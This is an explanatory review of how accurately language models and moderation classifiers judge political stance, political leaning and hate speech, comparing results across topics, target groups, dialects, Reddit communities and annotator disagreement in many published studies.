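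The sample is far too small to answer this question. Five of the seven political topics were positive and two negative, so the political AUC depends on only ten pairs of a positive and a negative topic, and each negative topic appears in half of them. The 14 social topics make 48 such pairs. Debevc and colleagues ran 300 variations of the prompt for each model, but these don't add topics. They present the breakdown by kind of topic as descriptive only.

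Political topics vary in how hard they are to classify. In Debevc and colleagues' results, the larger models did well on multiculturalism, endangered species and trade-union bargaining, and poorly on voter photo ID, abstinence-only sex education and the mandatory retirement age. Accuracy can differ more between topics under the same heading than between headings. Debevc and colleagues suggest that the models did poorly where the gold label went against the models' apparent leanings, but their test wasn't designed to establish that.

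### Left, centre or right on unfamiliar texts

Political leaning is harder to classify than stance because it isn't tied to a named person or policy. Scores depend heavily on how closely the test texts resemble the training texts. Volf and Simko measured this with ten collections of news articles, tweets, podcast descriptions and short statements. They trained a classifier on nine collections, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each collection had been left out.

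One study's best-tuned version of POLITICS, a RoBERTa model that other researchers had trained further on political news, averaged an F1 of 84.9 on the kinds of text it had trained on and 64.1 on collections left out of its training. Results on the left-out collections ranged from 42.9 on a set of short news texts to 86.5 on statements that GPT-4 had written to represent an ideology. Part of that range comes from the labels, because guessing would score about 50 on collections with no centre category and about 33 on the rest. The collections also differ in source and format, not just in the issues they cover, so the drop can't be attributed to issues alone.

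One of these collections allows a comparison across three research teams. It contains more than 35,000 news articles labelled left, centre or right by AllSides, a company that rates media bias. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (*Left, Right, or Center?*, 2026) gave nine general language models a few worked examples and asked them to label 12,000 of the articles, split evenly between the three labels. Chatterjee and Bauer tested plain RoBERTa on a balanced selection of articles from publishers missing from its training data.

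| Classifier | What it had seen | F1 out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, a trained classifier (Volf and Simko) | Articles from this collection and nine others | 89 |
| The same design (Volf and Simko) | Only the nine other collections | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Kennedy and colleagues) | A few examples in the prompt | 46 |
| GPT-5 (Kennedy and colleagues) | A few examples in the prompt | 45 |
| Plain RoBERTa (Chatterjee and Bauer) | Articles by other publishers | 34 |

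The teams used different samples and training methods, so only the large differences mean much. On publishers it had never seen, RoBERTa scored almost exactly what guessing would, which is about 33. This is probably because trained classifiers partly learn to recognise an outlet's house style and then return that outlet's leaning. Volf and Simko acknowledge this possibility and say their models need more testing to rule it out. If this explanation is right, the score of 89 is weak evidence of how well the classifier would judge an unfamiliar writer on any issue.

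The scores of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the nine, look less poor when compared with RoBERTa's 34. Both models' main error was labelling too many articles "centre". Kennedy and colleagues didn't break the scores down by issue, so their results can't show whether the models were worse on immigration than on taxation, for example. They also treat the AllSides labels as a practical reference rather than the truth, because a single label can miss how an article's framing varies from issue to issue.

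### Where accuracy is high and even

Classifiers are much better at identifying what a text is about than at judging its political leaning. Volf and Simko trained POLITICS to do both, separating political from non-political texts and classifying their leaning. On collections left out of training, F1 fell from 97.8 to 92.5 for detecting political texts and from 83.2 to 60.8 for judging leaning. An existing classifier of political content had 33% accuracy on one news collection because of faulty labels. Volf and Simko had labeled the whole collection as political, but when they read the articles the classifier had rejected, most were not about politics.

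Accuracy can also be similar across topics because researchers worked to make it so. Hemmatian and colleagues studied six social distinctions, including race and body weight, and trained a separate classifier for each to judge whether a Reddit post was really about it. Each classifier learned from about 1,500 posts that two trained annotators had rated. When human checks found that more than 10% of the posts for a distinction were irrelevant, the researchers retrained its classifier on more examples and wrote rules to remove phrases it kept getting wrong, such as the name "Walter White".

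Hemmatian and colleagues tuned the retrained classifiers to reject borderline posts, so the evenness is in precision, and the classifiers may have missed relevant posts. They also labelled only whether a post was moralising at all, because published classifiers that sort texts by type of moral concern, such as fairness or loyalty, vary widely in accuracy from one type to another.

Stance can be easy to classify too. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, used a vote among three language models (GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude Sonnet) to label the stance of videos about Donald Trump, Israel and Palestine, and ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. The winning label matched the known side of the account that posted the video for 90.3% of videos on Trump, 95.8% on Israel and Palestine, and 94.1% on ICE. Agreement was similar in Arabic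 (93.4%) and English (92.6%).

The ICE figure is weak evidence. The study had only 32 videos on that topic, and the only fraction with a denominator of 32 or less that rounds to 94.1% is 16/17. With so few videos, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 99%. The published totals imply roughly 330 videos for each of the other two topics, which is enough to take their high agreement seriously. However, those videos aren't independent, because they came from a few dozen accounts.

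Three features of the design made the task easier than labelling a random feed. Ibrahim and Girmay chose accounts that had publicly taken a side, including party organisations, campaigns and commentators. They measured agreement only on videos with a clear stance, which excluded about a fifth of the 940 on-topic videos. They also counted a label as correct if it matched the account's side. Human annotators checked 300 videos for relevance and topic but didn't label stance.

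The choice of accounts probably matters most. Volf and Simko cite work by Cohen and Ruths in which leaning classifiers were more than 90% accurate on tweets by politicians and politically vocal users, but barely reached 65% on ordinary users. Committed partisans use slogans and state their position plainly, while other people often mention an issue in passing or hold mixed views. An issue may therefore look easy to classify in one dataset and hard in another if different people posted in each. A fair comparison between issues would need posts on each one from the same kinds of people.

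## How much does accuracy differ between communities?

Classifiers detect hostility toward some groups better than hostility toward others, and they also read some groups' own posts better than others'.

### Posts aimed at different groups

Debevc and colleagues tested how well their eight open models detected hate speech against ten target groups. For each group, they took 666 hateful texts and 666 harmless ones from an existing corpus of labelled hate speech instead of building sentences from templates. They named the group in the prompt and asked whether the text was hate speech against it.

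Averaged over the eight models, AUC ranged from 0.57 for women, not far above chance, to 0.69 for LGBTQ+ people. The table also gives the errors of Gemma 3 27B, with false positive rates calculated from the published precision and recall. Because half of each set is hateful, the false positive rate equals recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision. Rounding limits its accuracy to about two points.

| Target group | Average AUC, eight models | Gemma 3 27B: AUC | Gemma 3 27B: hateful texts missed | Gemma 3 27B: harmless texts flagged |
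|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ people | 0.69 | 0.74 | 4% | 67% |
| Christians | 0.67 | 0.75 | 40% | 25% |
| Latinx people | 0.65 | 0.73 | 17% | 47% |
| Men | 0.65 | 0.70 | 32% | 38% |
| Jews | 0.64 | 0.71 | 15% | 54% |
| Asian people | 0.63 | 0.70 | 27% | 43% |
| White people | 0.59 | 0.64 | 31% | 52% |
| Muslims | 0.59 | 0.64 | 31% | 50% |
| Black people | 0.58 | 0.64 | 20% | 63% |
| Women | 0.57 | 0.60 | 41% | 46% |

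Every model had its highest AUC on LGBTQ+ people or Christians and its lowest on women or Black people. The order of the bottom four groups means little, since their AUCs are within 0.02 of each other. But with 666 texts of each kind, chance moves one group's AUC by only about 0.03 either way, so it does not explain the gap between the top and bottom groups. The gap may not hold for other texts, because all eight models judged the same ones. If the texts about women happened to be unusually ambiguous or badly labelled, every model would do badly on them.

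The ranking doesn't separate minorities from majorities. White people are near the bottom and Christians near the top, and men and women are 0.08 apart.

Larger models did better on every group, but the gap between groups grew. From the smallest Gemma model to the largest, AUC rose from 0.52 to 0.75 on Christians but only from 0.51 to 0.60 on women. These models are small by current standards and had to answer without reasoning first, so a stronger system would probably score higher overall. It is harder to guess whether its gap between groups would be narrower.

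Gemma 3 27B had almost the same AUC for LGBTQ+ people and Christians but made opposite errors on them, a difference that AUC alone doesn't show. It caught nearly all the hate against LGBTQ+ people but also flagged two-thirds of the harmless texts in that set. For Christians, it missed 40% of the hate and flagged a quarter of the harmless texts.

### Commercial moderation services

Many platforms buy moderation from a technology company instead of running their own model. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million queries to five such services between March and August 2024. Their audit again divides the data by target group. They used three datasets of posts and comments written by people and one, ToxiGen, of machine-generated statements.

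The table compares two of the collections of real posts. HateXplain contains mostly overt hate, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus focuses on stereotypes and implied hostility.

| Service | HateXplain: harmless flagged | HateXplain: hateful missed | Social Bias corpus: harmless flagged | Social Bias corpus: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 44% | 20% | 13% | 25% |
| Google Natural Language | 77% | 4% | 50% | 22% |
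| Microsoft Azure | 61% | 10% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 41% | 9% | 9% | 53% |
| Perspective | 42% | 21% | 22% | 55% |

All five services flagged more harmless posts in HateXplain and missed more hateful posts in the Social Bias corpus. OpenAI's service missed 9% of hateful posts in HateXplain and 53% in the Social Bias corpus.

Part of the problem is the threshold for flagging text. On ToxiGen's machine-generated statements, Perspective had an AUC of 0.83, which means it usually scored hateful statements above harmless ones. It still missed 75% of the hateful statements because their scores fell below the threshold.

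A threshold can also be far too low for one group. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although only 200 of the 400 were hateful. It must therefore have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless statements.

To measure the effect of a group's name alone, the auditors replaced it and left the rest of the sentence unchanged, using about 25,700 pairs of template sentences and 9,200 pairs based on real HateXplain posts. Averaged across the services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 for toxicity, compared with 0.36 for "Being Christian is fun". Some names lowered the score. "Being Asian is fun" scored 0.21, compared with 0.33 for "Being white is fun".

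Terms for LGBTQ+ people raised scores in every service and on both sets of sentences. "Gay" raised them by an average of 0.24 compared with its counterpart, but "LGBTQ+" by only 0.05. OpenAI's service was the least sensitive to group names.

The audit and the test by Debevc and colleagues differ on which groups fare worst. The audit compares groups using a variant of AUC, calculated on an equal mix of each group's posts and a random sample of the whole collection. By this measure, the services generally did best on posts about women. The rankings also changed between collections within the audit. OpenAI's service did worst on posts about LGBTQ+ people in Civil Comments, a set of comments published by Jigsaw, with a score of 0.72, but did best on them in HateXplain, with 0.95. Amazon's service showed the same reversal.

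Classifier accuracy differs between target groups in nearly every test, but the ranking of groups isn't stable enough to generalize from one platform to another. A finding that classifiers are "worst on women" or "worst on LGBTQ+ people" therefore depends as much on the texts tested as on the classifiers.

### How a service can over-flag and under-protect the same group

The audit found that some services were both too strict and too lenient toward the same group. They often flagged harmless posts containing words such as "gay", and they missed implied hate against LGBTQ+ people.

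Suppose a classifier gives every post a score of 0.1, adds 0.3 if the post names a minority group, adds 0.4 if it contains a hostile word, and flags anything above 0.5. "I'm sick of people calling Muslims terrorists" names Muslims and contains the hostile word "terrorists", so it scores 0.8 and gets flagged, although its writer is defending Muslims. "Once the headscarves move in, decent families move out" names no group and contains no hostile word, so it scores 0.1 and stays up.

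No threshold can fix both errors. A threshold low enough to flag the headscarf post would also flag every other post on the platform, and one high enough to avoid flagging the defender's post would miss "Muslims are terrorists", which also scores 0.8. The classifier is too strict with posts that name the group and too lenient with posts that only allude to it.

The auditors checked whether real errors follow this pattern by reading a sample of 928 wrongly flagged texts and 1,086 missed ones from HateXplain and ToxiGen. They also used a method called SHAP, which hides words in turn to estimate how much each one contributed to the score. The shares varied by service:

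| Why the service was wrong | Share of its errors of that kind |
|---|---|
| *Harmless texts it flagged* | |
| The text merely mentioned a group | 6–27% |
| The text described a hateful subject without endorsing it | 9–35% |
| The text was counter-speech, which opposes hate and often quotes it | 6–9% |
| The text used a slur that its target group has reclaimed | 0–10% |
| *Hateful texts it missed* | |
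| The text implied its hostility, for example through a joke | 19–28% |
| The text used an unfamiliar name for the group | 8–15% |

The categories are approximate. Two coders working separately reached a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6 and marked 9–18% of the texts as unclear. They also judged that 2–13% of the texts with a "harmless" gold label were hateful and that 7–12% of those with a "hateful" label were not, so the services' true error rates are probably somewhat lower than the published ones.

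### Politicians, partisans and everyone else

Sorting posts by their writers' politics or background is harder, since most people don't announce either, so early researchers studied people who did. By 2012 several programs could reportedly tell Republican from Democratic Twitter users with more than 90% accuracy. Cohen and Ruths (2013) pointed out in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter* that these programs had been tested only on politicians and people who had publicly declared a party.

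The study divided real tweets by author. It took up to 1,000 recent tweets from each person in three groups of American users and trained a separate classifier of the same kind on each group's tweets.

| Users | Number | Source of the party label | Accuracy | Accuracy from always guessing the larger party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governors and members of Congress | 397 | Official websites | 91% | 51% |
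| Politically active users | 1,837 | The user's own profile | 84% | 53% |
| Ordinary users who mention politics | 262 | Majority of five paid readers | 68% | 60% |

The 65% mentioned earlier comes from the paper's abstract, but the results give 68%. Either way, the classifier was only slightly better on ordinary users than a program that always answered "Democrat". With 262 users, the margin of error is about 6 points.

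These ordinary users were also easier to classify than most. Cohen and Ruths started with 10,000 random users and kept only the roughly 3% who had used a political hashtag and whose leaning at least three of the five readers agreed on. Nobody knows how accurate the classifier would have been on the rest, because there was nothing to check it against.

A lack of suitable training data probably doesn't explain the drop. A classifier trained on politically active users reached 69% accuracy on ordinary users, about the same as one trained on ordinary users. For a classifier trained on politicians and tested on ordinary users, the paper reports 11% in its text but 66% in its table. The table is more believable, because a classifier that chose the wrong one of two parties 89% of the time would be right 89% of the time if its answers were reversed.

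Ordinary users' tweets revealed less about their politics. Cohen and Ruths found that the topics Republicans and Democrats wrote about overlapped by 37% among politicians, 48% among active users and 61% among ordinary users. Newer classifiers interpret text far better than the word-counting programs of 2013, but they still can't infer a user's politics from posts that give no sign of them.

### Dialect and writing style

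African-American English is a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary that many but not all African Americans speak. Hate speech classifiers have a history of mistaking it for abuse. According to an audit by Hartmann and colleagues, Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that markers of the dialect in labelled tweets appeared with hate labels more often than markers of white-aligned English did. This comparison groups real posts by the writer's dialect.

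The audit found traces of the same problem in commercial services, where its coders attributed between 1% and 7% of each service's wrongful flags to dialect. Because these figures are shares of the errors, they don't show how often the services flag harmless posts in African-American English. Measuring that would take a test set sorted by dialect.

In *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025) compared stance detection on tweets in African-American English and standard American English. They ran a dialect-identification program on about 20,900 real tweets about Joe Biden, Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, and it labeled 339 of them as African-American English. They then tested five language models, including GPT-3.5 and an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, on these tweets and on equally large samples in standard American English.

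For each politician and each stance, Dubreuil and colleagues calculated how much more often a model correctly recognised the stance in one dialect than in the other. The average gap, ignoring its direction, ranged from 0.04 for GPT-3.5 to 0.09 for Mistral, a small open model. According to the abstract, models wrongly associate African-American English with opposition to Trump, but in the results only one model, FLAN, tended to do this, and Dubreuil and colleagues describe the dialect bias as very small.

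Even those small gaps may be mostly noise. If the 339 tweets were divided evenly among three politicians and two stances, each comparison used about 57 tweets in African-American English. With so few, chance alone would produce an average gap of around 0.05 in an unbiased model. The test therefore rules out a large dialect gap in these models but not a moderate one. The dialect program's mistakes would also make any real difference harder to detect. The results cover only stance, so they don't show whether hate speech classifiers, where the older evidence of bias comes from, are biased.

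The same researchers found larger gaps when they sorted texts by reading difficulty, a crude proxy for the author's education. They scored tweets and real posts from a debating website with a standard formula based on sentence and word length. The average gap ranged from 0.07 for Llama to 0.20 for Falcon, another small open model.

The clearest pattern was in posts about marijuana. Several models were less likely to recognise opposition to legalisation when the post was simply written, by as much as 0.4 for Mistral. The size of this gap is uncertain because marijuana had the fewest posts of any topic.

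### Forums with their own rules

Reddit consists of thousands of forums, called subreddits, where volunteer moderators write and enforce their own rules. A joke that is welcome in one may break the rules of another. In the following tests, each slice is a subreddit, the comments are real, and the gold label is what the moderators did with each comment.

*Watch Your Language* (Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 as a moderator for 95 subreddits. For each subreddit, the model received the description and rules, then judged which comments it would remove from a set of 500 that moderators had removed and 500 they had left up, all from 2016 and 2017. Across subreddits, its median accuracy was 63.7%. Median precision was 83%, but median recall was only 40%.

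Accuracy ranged from 81.5% on r/movies to 38.5% on r/askscience, where scientists answer the public's questions. On r/askscience the model found just 11% of the removed comments. Kumar and colleagues describe its accuracy there as worse than a coin toss, but the raw figures overstate the gap between the forums. The published precision and recall imply that about two-thirds of the scored r/askscience comments were removals, which lowers accuracy for any model that seldom removes anything. Balanced accuracy works out to about 54% for r/askscience and 82% for r/movies. That is still a 28-point gap, and the model was barely better than chance on r/askscience.

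Kumar and colleagues suggest that moderating expert forums takes knowledge the model wasn't given. A moderator of r/askscience may remove a polite answer because it is wrong or speculative. Adding Reddit's general rules to the instructions or telling the model to think step by step left recall on r/askscience at 11%.

Most of the model's errors (87%) were misses, but the mix of errors varied by forum. On a subreddit for sharing sexual images, 68% of its errors were wrongful removals, often because it flagged the sexual content the subreddit is for.

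The model's median recall also fell from 63% to 40% between its March and June 2023 versions, and precision rose from 75% to 83%, although the rules and comments were the same. A forum that had tested the March version would have found its moderation much more lenient with the June version.

More recent models still have this problem. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini Flash, on 24,000 comments from the public moderation logs of 24 subreddits, mostly about politics or other controversial subjects. The prompts included the subreddit's rules. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, reached a macro-F1 of about 0.61 on comments where the human moderators hadn't disagreed. On comments where moderators had overruled one another, it reached 0.51, about what guessing would give.

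Alipour and colleagues estimated how much the subreddit itself mattered in the disputed cases. The Llama model matched a human moderator's decision about 53% of the time in an average subreddit, 46% in a subreddit one standard deviation below average, and 60% in a subreddit one standard deviation above. A difference of one standard deviation in the clarity of a comment's text had a similar effect.

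Some of this is due to the moderation logs rather than the models. Almost 40% of the comments were logged because moderators had put a whole thread under review, which a model can't detect from the comment alone. Moderators also contradicted each other in about one case in seven.

The simpler bots that subreddits already use also make uneven errors. In 87% of the disputed cases, a bot acted first and a human made the final decision, usually restoring something the bot had removed. One bot enforcing a ban on transgender topics removed a comment containing "entrenched" because its filter looked for the letters "tren". Only that subreddit had this rule, so the error occurred only there. How often humans correct such mistakes also varies between subreddits, so a wrongly removed comment is more likely to stay removed in some than in others.

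*Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) likewise found that instructed models reach only moderate accuracy on Reddit. They struggle with community-specific rules but do better on widely shared rules, such as those against incivility and hate speech. This would explain why r/movies was easy, since its moderators presumably remove mostly what almost any forum would remove.

Some local rules seem to be ones that can be learned mainly from moderators' past decisions. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a Reddit comment breaks a rule and, if so, which one. In the six subreddits with the most data, including r/changemyview and r/israelpalestine, showing the model Jev similar past decisions raised its score by about 12 points, even though it already had the full list of written rules. The gain was only about 5 points on a broader set of Reddit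 cases, and another model, Laya, benefited much less.

Accuracy may depend on how a forum's members talk as well as on its rules. *The Language of Approval* (2025) compared a model trained on posts from all over Reddit with models trained on single subreddits. The models predicted which posts users would approve of, not which ones moderators would remove. Subreddits whose discussions differed most in meaning from the Reddit average did better with their own model, while those closer to the average and those devoted to memes and images did better with the general one.

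## Why is ambiguous or emotional language harder to classify?

Some posts are hard to classify in any forum because their words suggest one label but their meaning fits another. Classifiers make more errors on issues and in communities where people often write this way.

### Sarcasm and hints

A sarcastic post might read, "Great, another tax cut for billionaires. My landlord must be so relieved." The writer opposes the tax cut, but the cheerful words could lead a stance classifier to label the post "for".

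Rostami, Rahimzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *POLITISKY24*, estimated whether 8,467 users of Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, supported or opposed Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. For each user and candidate, a search program picked the five posts that seemed most favourable and the five that seemed most hostile, and a language model judged the user's stance from them. The best model, DeepSeek-Chat-v3, agreed with human experts on 81.2% of the labels for a test group of 446 users. The researchers then sorted its errors by cause:

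| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning, particularly about sarcasm or irony | 33% |
| Posts with more than one valid reading | 25% |
| Too little relevant material among the selected posts | 21% |
| Overlooking clear evidence in the selected posts | about 14% |
| Other, such as not knowing what an emoji signals | about 7% |

The first row covers other faulty reasoning as well as sarcasm. The shares are based on only about 170 errors, so the larger ones could be off by 6 or 7 percentage points.

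Hints cause the opposite problem to loud sarcasm because they give a classifier very little to react to. "Funny how things started vanishing from the shop the week that family moved in" contains no slur or threat and doesn't name a group, so a hate speech classifier will probably miss it. The commercial services in the earlier audit often missed this kind of hostility.

*Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (Jin, Wanner and Koya, 2024) reports that the accuracy of hate speech detectors depends on how strongly a message expresses a stereotype. The study used about 4,400 messages that GPT-3.5 had written to fit HateCheck's tests. A program scored how warm or cold each message was toward its target group, and how competent or incompetent it made the group sound. The detector Perspective was most accurate on messages at the extremes of these scales and least accurate on mild ones. The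 other detectors showed a similar trend.

### Quoting hate to condemn it

Suppose a post reads, "My uncle told the whole table that refugees are vermin. I left before dessert." The writer repeats a hateful claim to reject it, but a classifier that reacts to "refugees are vermin" wrongly flags the post. Philosophers distinguish between using words, as the uncle does, and mentioning them, as the writer does.

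Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested classifiers on statements paired with replies that people had written to rebut them. On average, a reply repeated about 3.4 consecutive words from the statement it answered. These are the results for hate speech:

| Classifier | Replies wrongly labelled hateful | Hateful statements missed |
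|---|---|---|
| Perspective (toxicity score) | 20% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 20% |

The margins of error are 5 to 9 points, so the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could be due to chance. GPT-4 also labelled 10% of replies that corrected misinformation as misinformation.

To test whether confusing mention with use caused these errors, the researchers also asked the models whether each text was a use or a mention. GPT-4 flagged 15.8% of the replies as harmful when it got that question wrong and 4.5% when it got it right. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because some replies may be so hard to interpret that a model gets both tasks wrong.

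Some later models still wrongly flag text because of its wording. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) tested language models on three moderation criteria and on a single safe-or-unsafe label. The models did well on the single label and found most unsafe texts. But on one criterion, most of their errors were false positives, which the paper attributes to surface-level signals in the text.

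### Anger at injustice, and the names of groups

A post can express anger and mention Black people without being hostile to them, as in "I'm sick with rage. Another Black mother died on that ward and nobody has apologised." Jin and colleagues found that either feature can mislead a detector.

They first isolated the effect of the group's name, using 2,331 of HateCheck's template sentences. They subtracted each template's median score from the scores of its sentences, then averaged the results for each group. If names had no effect, every average would be close to zero. All five detectors gave higher scores to sentences naming gay people, Black people or Muslims, and lower scores to sentences naming women or disabled people.

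The effect was largest in ToxDect, which its developers had trained to reduce bias. Naming Black people raised its score by almost 34 points out of 100. The effect was smaller in the larger of two versions of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that Meta built from a language model.

To study emotion, Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 identify the feelings in the GPT-3.5 messages. The table gives the share of harmless messages that each detector correctly left alone:

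| Detector | Harmless, positive emotion | Harmless, negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 91% | 32% |
| ToxDect | 85% | 48% |
| Perspective | 95% | 83% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | 94% | 85% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 98% | 94% |

HateBERT, a language model trained further on posts from banned Reddit communities, flagged more than two-thirds of the harmless messages that expressed negative emotions such as anger or sadness. The gap between the flagging rates for negative and positive messages shrinks to 4 percentage points for the largest model, but that is still too large to be chance with 523 negative messages and 811 positive ones.

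The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of emotion as well as the templates isolate the effect of names. Many harmless messages about hatred are sad or disapproving because they condemn it, and they may also quote hateful language. Some errors that look like the classifier confusing anger with hate could therefore come from these quotations.

### Why tone is a poor guide to stance

A sentiment program would correctly label the post "Shame on every senator who blocked the school meals bill" as negative. A researcher who used that label to measure opinion on school meals would then count a supporter as an opponent.

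*What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?* (2024) notes that emotions and opinions need not align, and cites several earlier researchers who made the same point, including Bestvater and Monroe. People still often use tone to measure opinion because sentiment programs are easy to get and need no training on the target.

Political scientists have measured what this costs. They compared tone and stance in 7,146 survey answers that mentioned Donald Trump and in a sample of tweets about Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court in 2018. They trained one copy of BERT, an open language model, to recognise tone and another to recognise stance. The scores are F1:

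| | Survey answers on Trump | Tweets on Kavanaugh |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between tone and stance | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| Trained on tone, tested on tone | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Trained on tone, tested on stance | 0.72 | Little better than chance |
| Trained on stance, tested on stance | 0.85 | 0.94 |

The classifier that recognised sentiment best was almost useless for identifying stance on the Kavanaugh tweets because both sides were angry, so a more accurate sentiment classifier wouldn't have helped. Kavanaugh's supporters resented the delay and the sexual assault allegation, which they considered false or irrelevant, while his opponents considered the allegation credible and serious.

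Using tone to measure stance can also change a researcher's conclusions. With the stance classifier, conservative users were far more likely than liberals to support Kavanaugh, as one would expect. With the tone classifier, that relationship disappeared, and he appeared unpopular with everyone. Negative tweets about the 2017 Women's March, a protest against the incoming Trump administration, were more likely to support the march than to oppose it.

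Criticism of a rival is hard to classify for a similar reason. "Four more years of that man would finish this country" supports the other candidate without mentioning her. Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models*, note that a classifier may have to infer support for one politician from opposition to another. People can easily get this inference backwards too. The paper itself gives "I am happy that Trump won this presidential race" as an example of a message favourable to Hillary Clinton, although it supports her opponent.

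Positive wording misleads classifiers too. When experts in the Bluesky study labelled a user as neither for nor against a candidate, the model called the user a supporter 19.2% of the time. This typically happened when users quoted the candidate or shared good news about the campaign without endorsing it. The model was much better at recognising opposition, which it identified 91.4% of the time.

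### Posts near the line

Most tests mix clear posts with doubtful ones. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) separates them more than most. The researchers labelled Bluesky posts according to the platform's moderation policy. One set contained posts that Bluesky's moderation system had already labelled as violations. Another contained posts that closely resembled these but had been left alone by Bluesky, which the researchers describe as near-boundary. They tested four models, including Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6, giving each the full policy.

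The published F1 scores were 0.92 on the posts that Bluesky had labelled and 0.77 to 0.83 on the similar ones. The error rates, calculated here from the published precision, recall and base rates, are more informative:

| | Posts Bluesky had labelled | Similar posts it had left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Share that the annotators judged to be violations | 84% | 35% |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.77–0.83 |
| Violations the models missed | 2–4% | 12–16% |
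| Harmless posts the models flagged | about 70% | 12–18% |

Nearly all of the difference in F1 comes from the base rate. If 84% of the similar posts had also been violations, the same error rates would have produced an F1 of 0.90 to 0.92. However, the models missed about four times as many violations among the near-boundary posts.

However, their worst errors were on the other set. The annotators judged about 160 of the posts that Bluesky had labelled to be harmless, but the models flagged most of them. These posts are arguably the real borderline cases, since Bluesky and the annotators had already disagreed about them. Flagging them counted as an error only because the annotators' labels were treated as correct.

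A classifier's confidence can help find doubtful posts. *Benchmarking System One Models* also tested Jev on a text-only version of the same collection. Jev was right about 94% of the time on the 72% of posts where its reported confidence was at least 0.8, and about 67% of the time on the rest.

### When readers disagree

Majumdar and colleagues examined posts that two of their models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, labelled differently. For example, one model labelled a crude insult about Christ "intolerance", while the other labelled it "rude". Two of the researchers independently judged which label was better for each post, and their agreement was low (Cohen's kappa of 0.27). They agreed on only 40% of the posts that one model had labelled rude and the other safe.

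This limits how accurate any classifier can appear to be. Suppose annotators give the majority reading 95% of the time on taxation posts and 80% of the time on abortion posts. The table takes a classifier that always finds the majority reading, so it couldn't do any better:

| | Taxation | Abortion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's accuracy against one annotator's labels | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
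| Classifier's accuracy against a majority vote of three annotators | 99% | 90% | 10 points |
| How often two annotators agree with each other | 90.5% | 68% | 22.5 points |

The classifier caused none of these gaps. Using three annotators per post narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because a majority vote on the abortion posts still produces the minority reading about one time in ten. The calculation assumes that annotators judge independently and that every post on an issue is equally divisive, though disagreement is probably concentrated in some posts.

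Annotators often disagree substantially about toxicity. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) reviews how much annotators of earlier datasets agreed beyond chance. Agreement was 0.5 for toxic comments on Wikipedia, 0.38 among researchers who already knew the definition of hate speech, and 0.25 for tweets rated on a four-point toxicity scale.

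On at least one task, recent models match human labels about as often as people agree with one another. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) tested whether models could recognise posts that Bluesky's moderators had labelled as rude. The models were 84% to 91% accurate, while human moderators agreed with one another on 83% to 92% of posts. A model that scored much higher against a single moderator's labels would be reproducing that moderator's judgments and might not be better at recognising rudeness.

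A disputed moderation decision doesn't always mean the comment is ambiguous. Alipour and colleagues measured how much a comment's text helped a trained model predict the moderators' final decision. The text helped less when human moderators had overruled one another than when they had not, but it helped more when a human had overruled a bot, because many of those comments were plainly harmless and had only triggered a keyword filter.

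### Is the disagreement noise or information?

One view is that disagreement among annotators is mostly noise. Annotators get tired, overlook context or misunderstand their instructions, and a majority vote removes most of these mistakes. Some evidence supports this. Reddit moderators who reversed another moderator's decision had on average 51 days more experience than that moderator, which suggests that some reversals corrected beginners' errors.

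Annotators also often find, when they review their answers, that they didn't really disagree. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a collection of toxic comments in their conversational context, annotators answered several questions about each comment and then reviewed their differences. At first they gave identical answers on between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected mistakes and counted different but equally right answers as agreement, they agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question.

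Others see annotator disagreement as information about the text and its readers. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024) argues that majority voting discards the perspectives that come from annotators' different backgrounds. In most of the ToxiREX disagreements that remained after review, the annotators still preferred their own reading but accepted that the other one was valid.

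Annotators' ratings also differ in ways that random mistakes wouldn't explain. According to the 2023 review, African American and LGBTQ annotators found the same collection of online comments more toxic than other annotators did. Annotators' political views can have a similar effect.

*Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, gives the example of a comment that three annotators call harmless and two call hateful. A majority vote labels it harmless, as if all five had agreed. That works if the two dissenters made mistakes, but if they judged the comment hateful because they belong to the group it mocks, the label leaves out information a moderator would want.

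Asking the same annotators twice would help to distinguish noise from real disagreement. Annotators who change their answers on a second reading are adding noise, and hiring more of them will produce a better label. If they all repeat their first answers, more labelling will only measure the split more precisely, and a classifier that reports a 40% chance of "hateful" describes the comment better than one that labels it "harmless". The survey describes disagreement deconvolution, a method by Gordon and colleagues that accounts for variation among annotators when estimating a classifier's performance.

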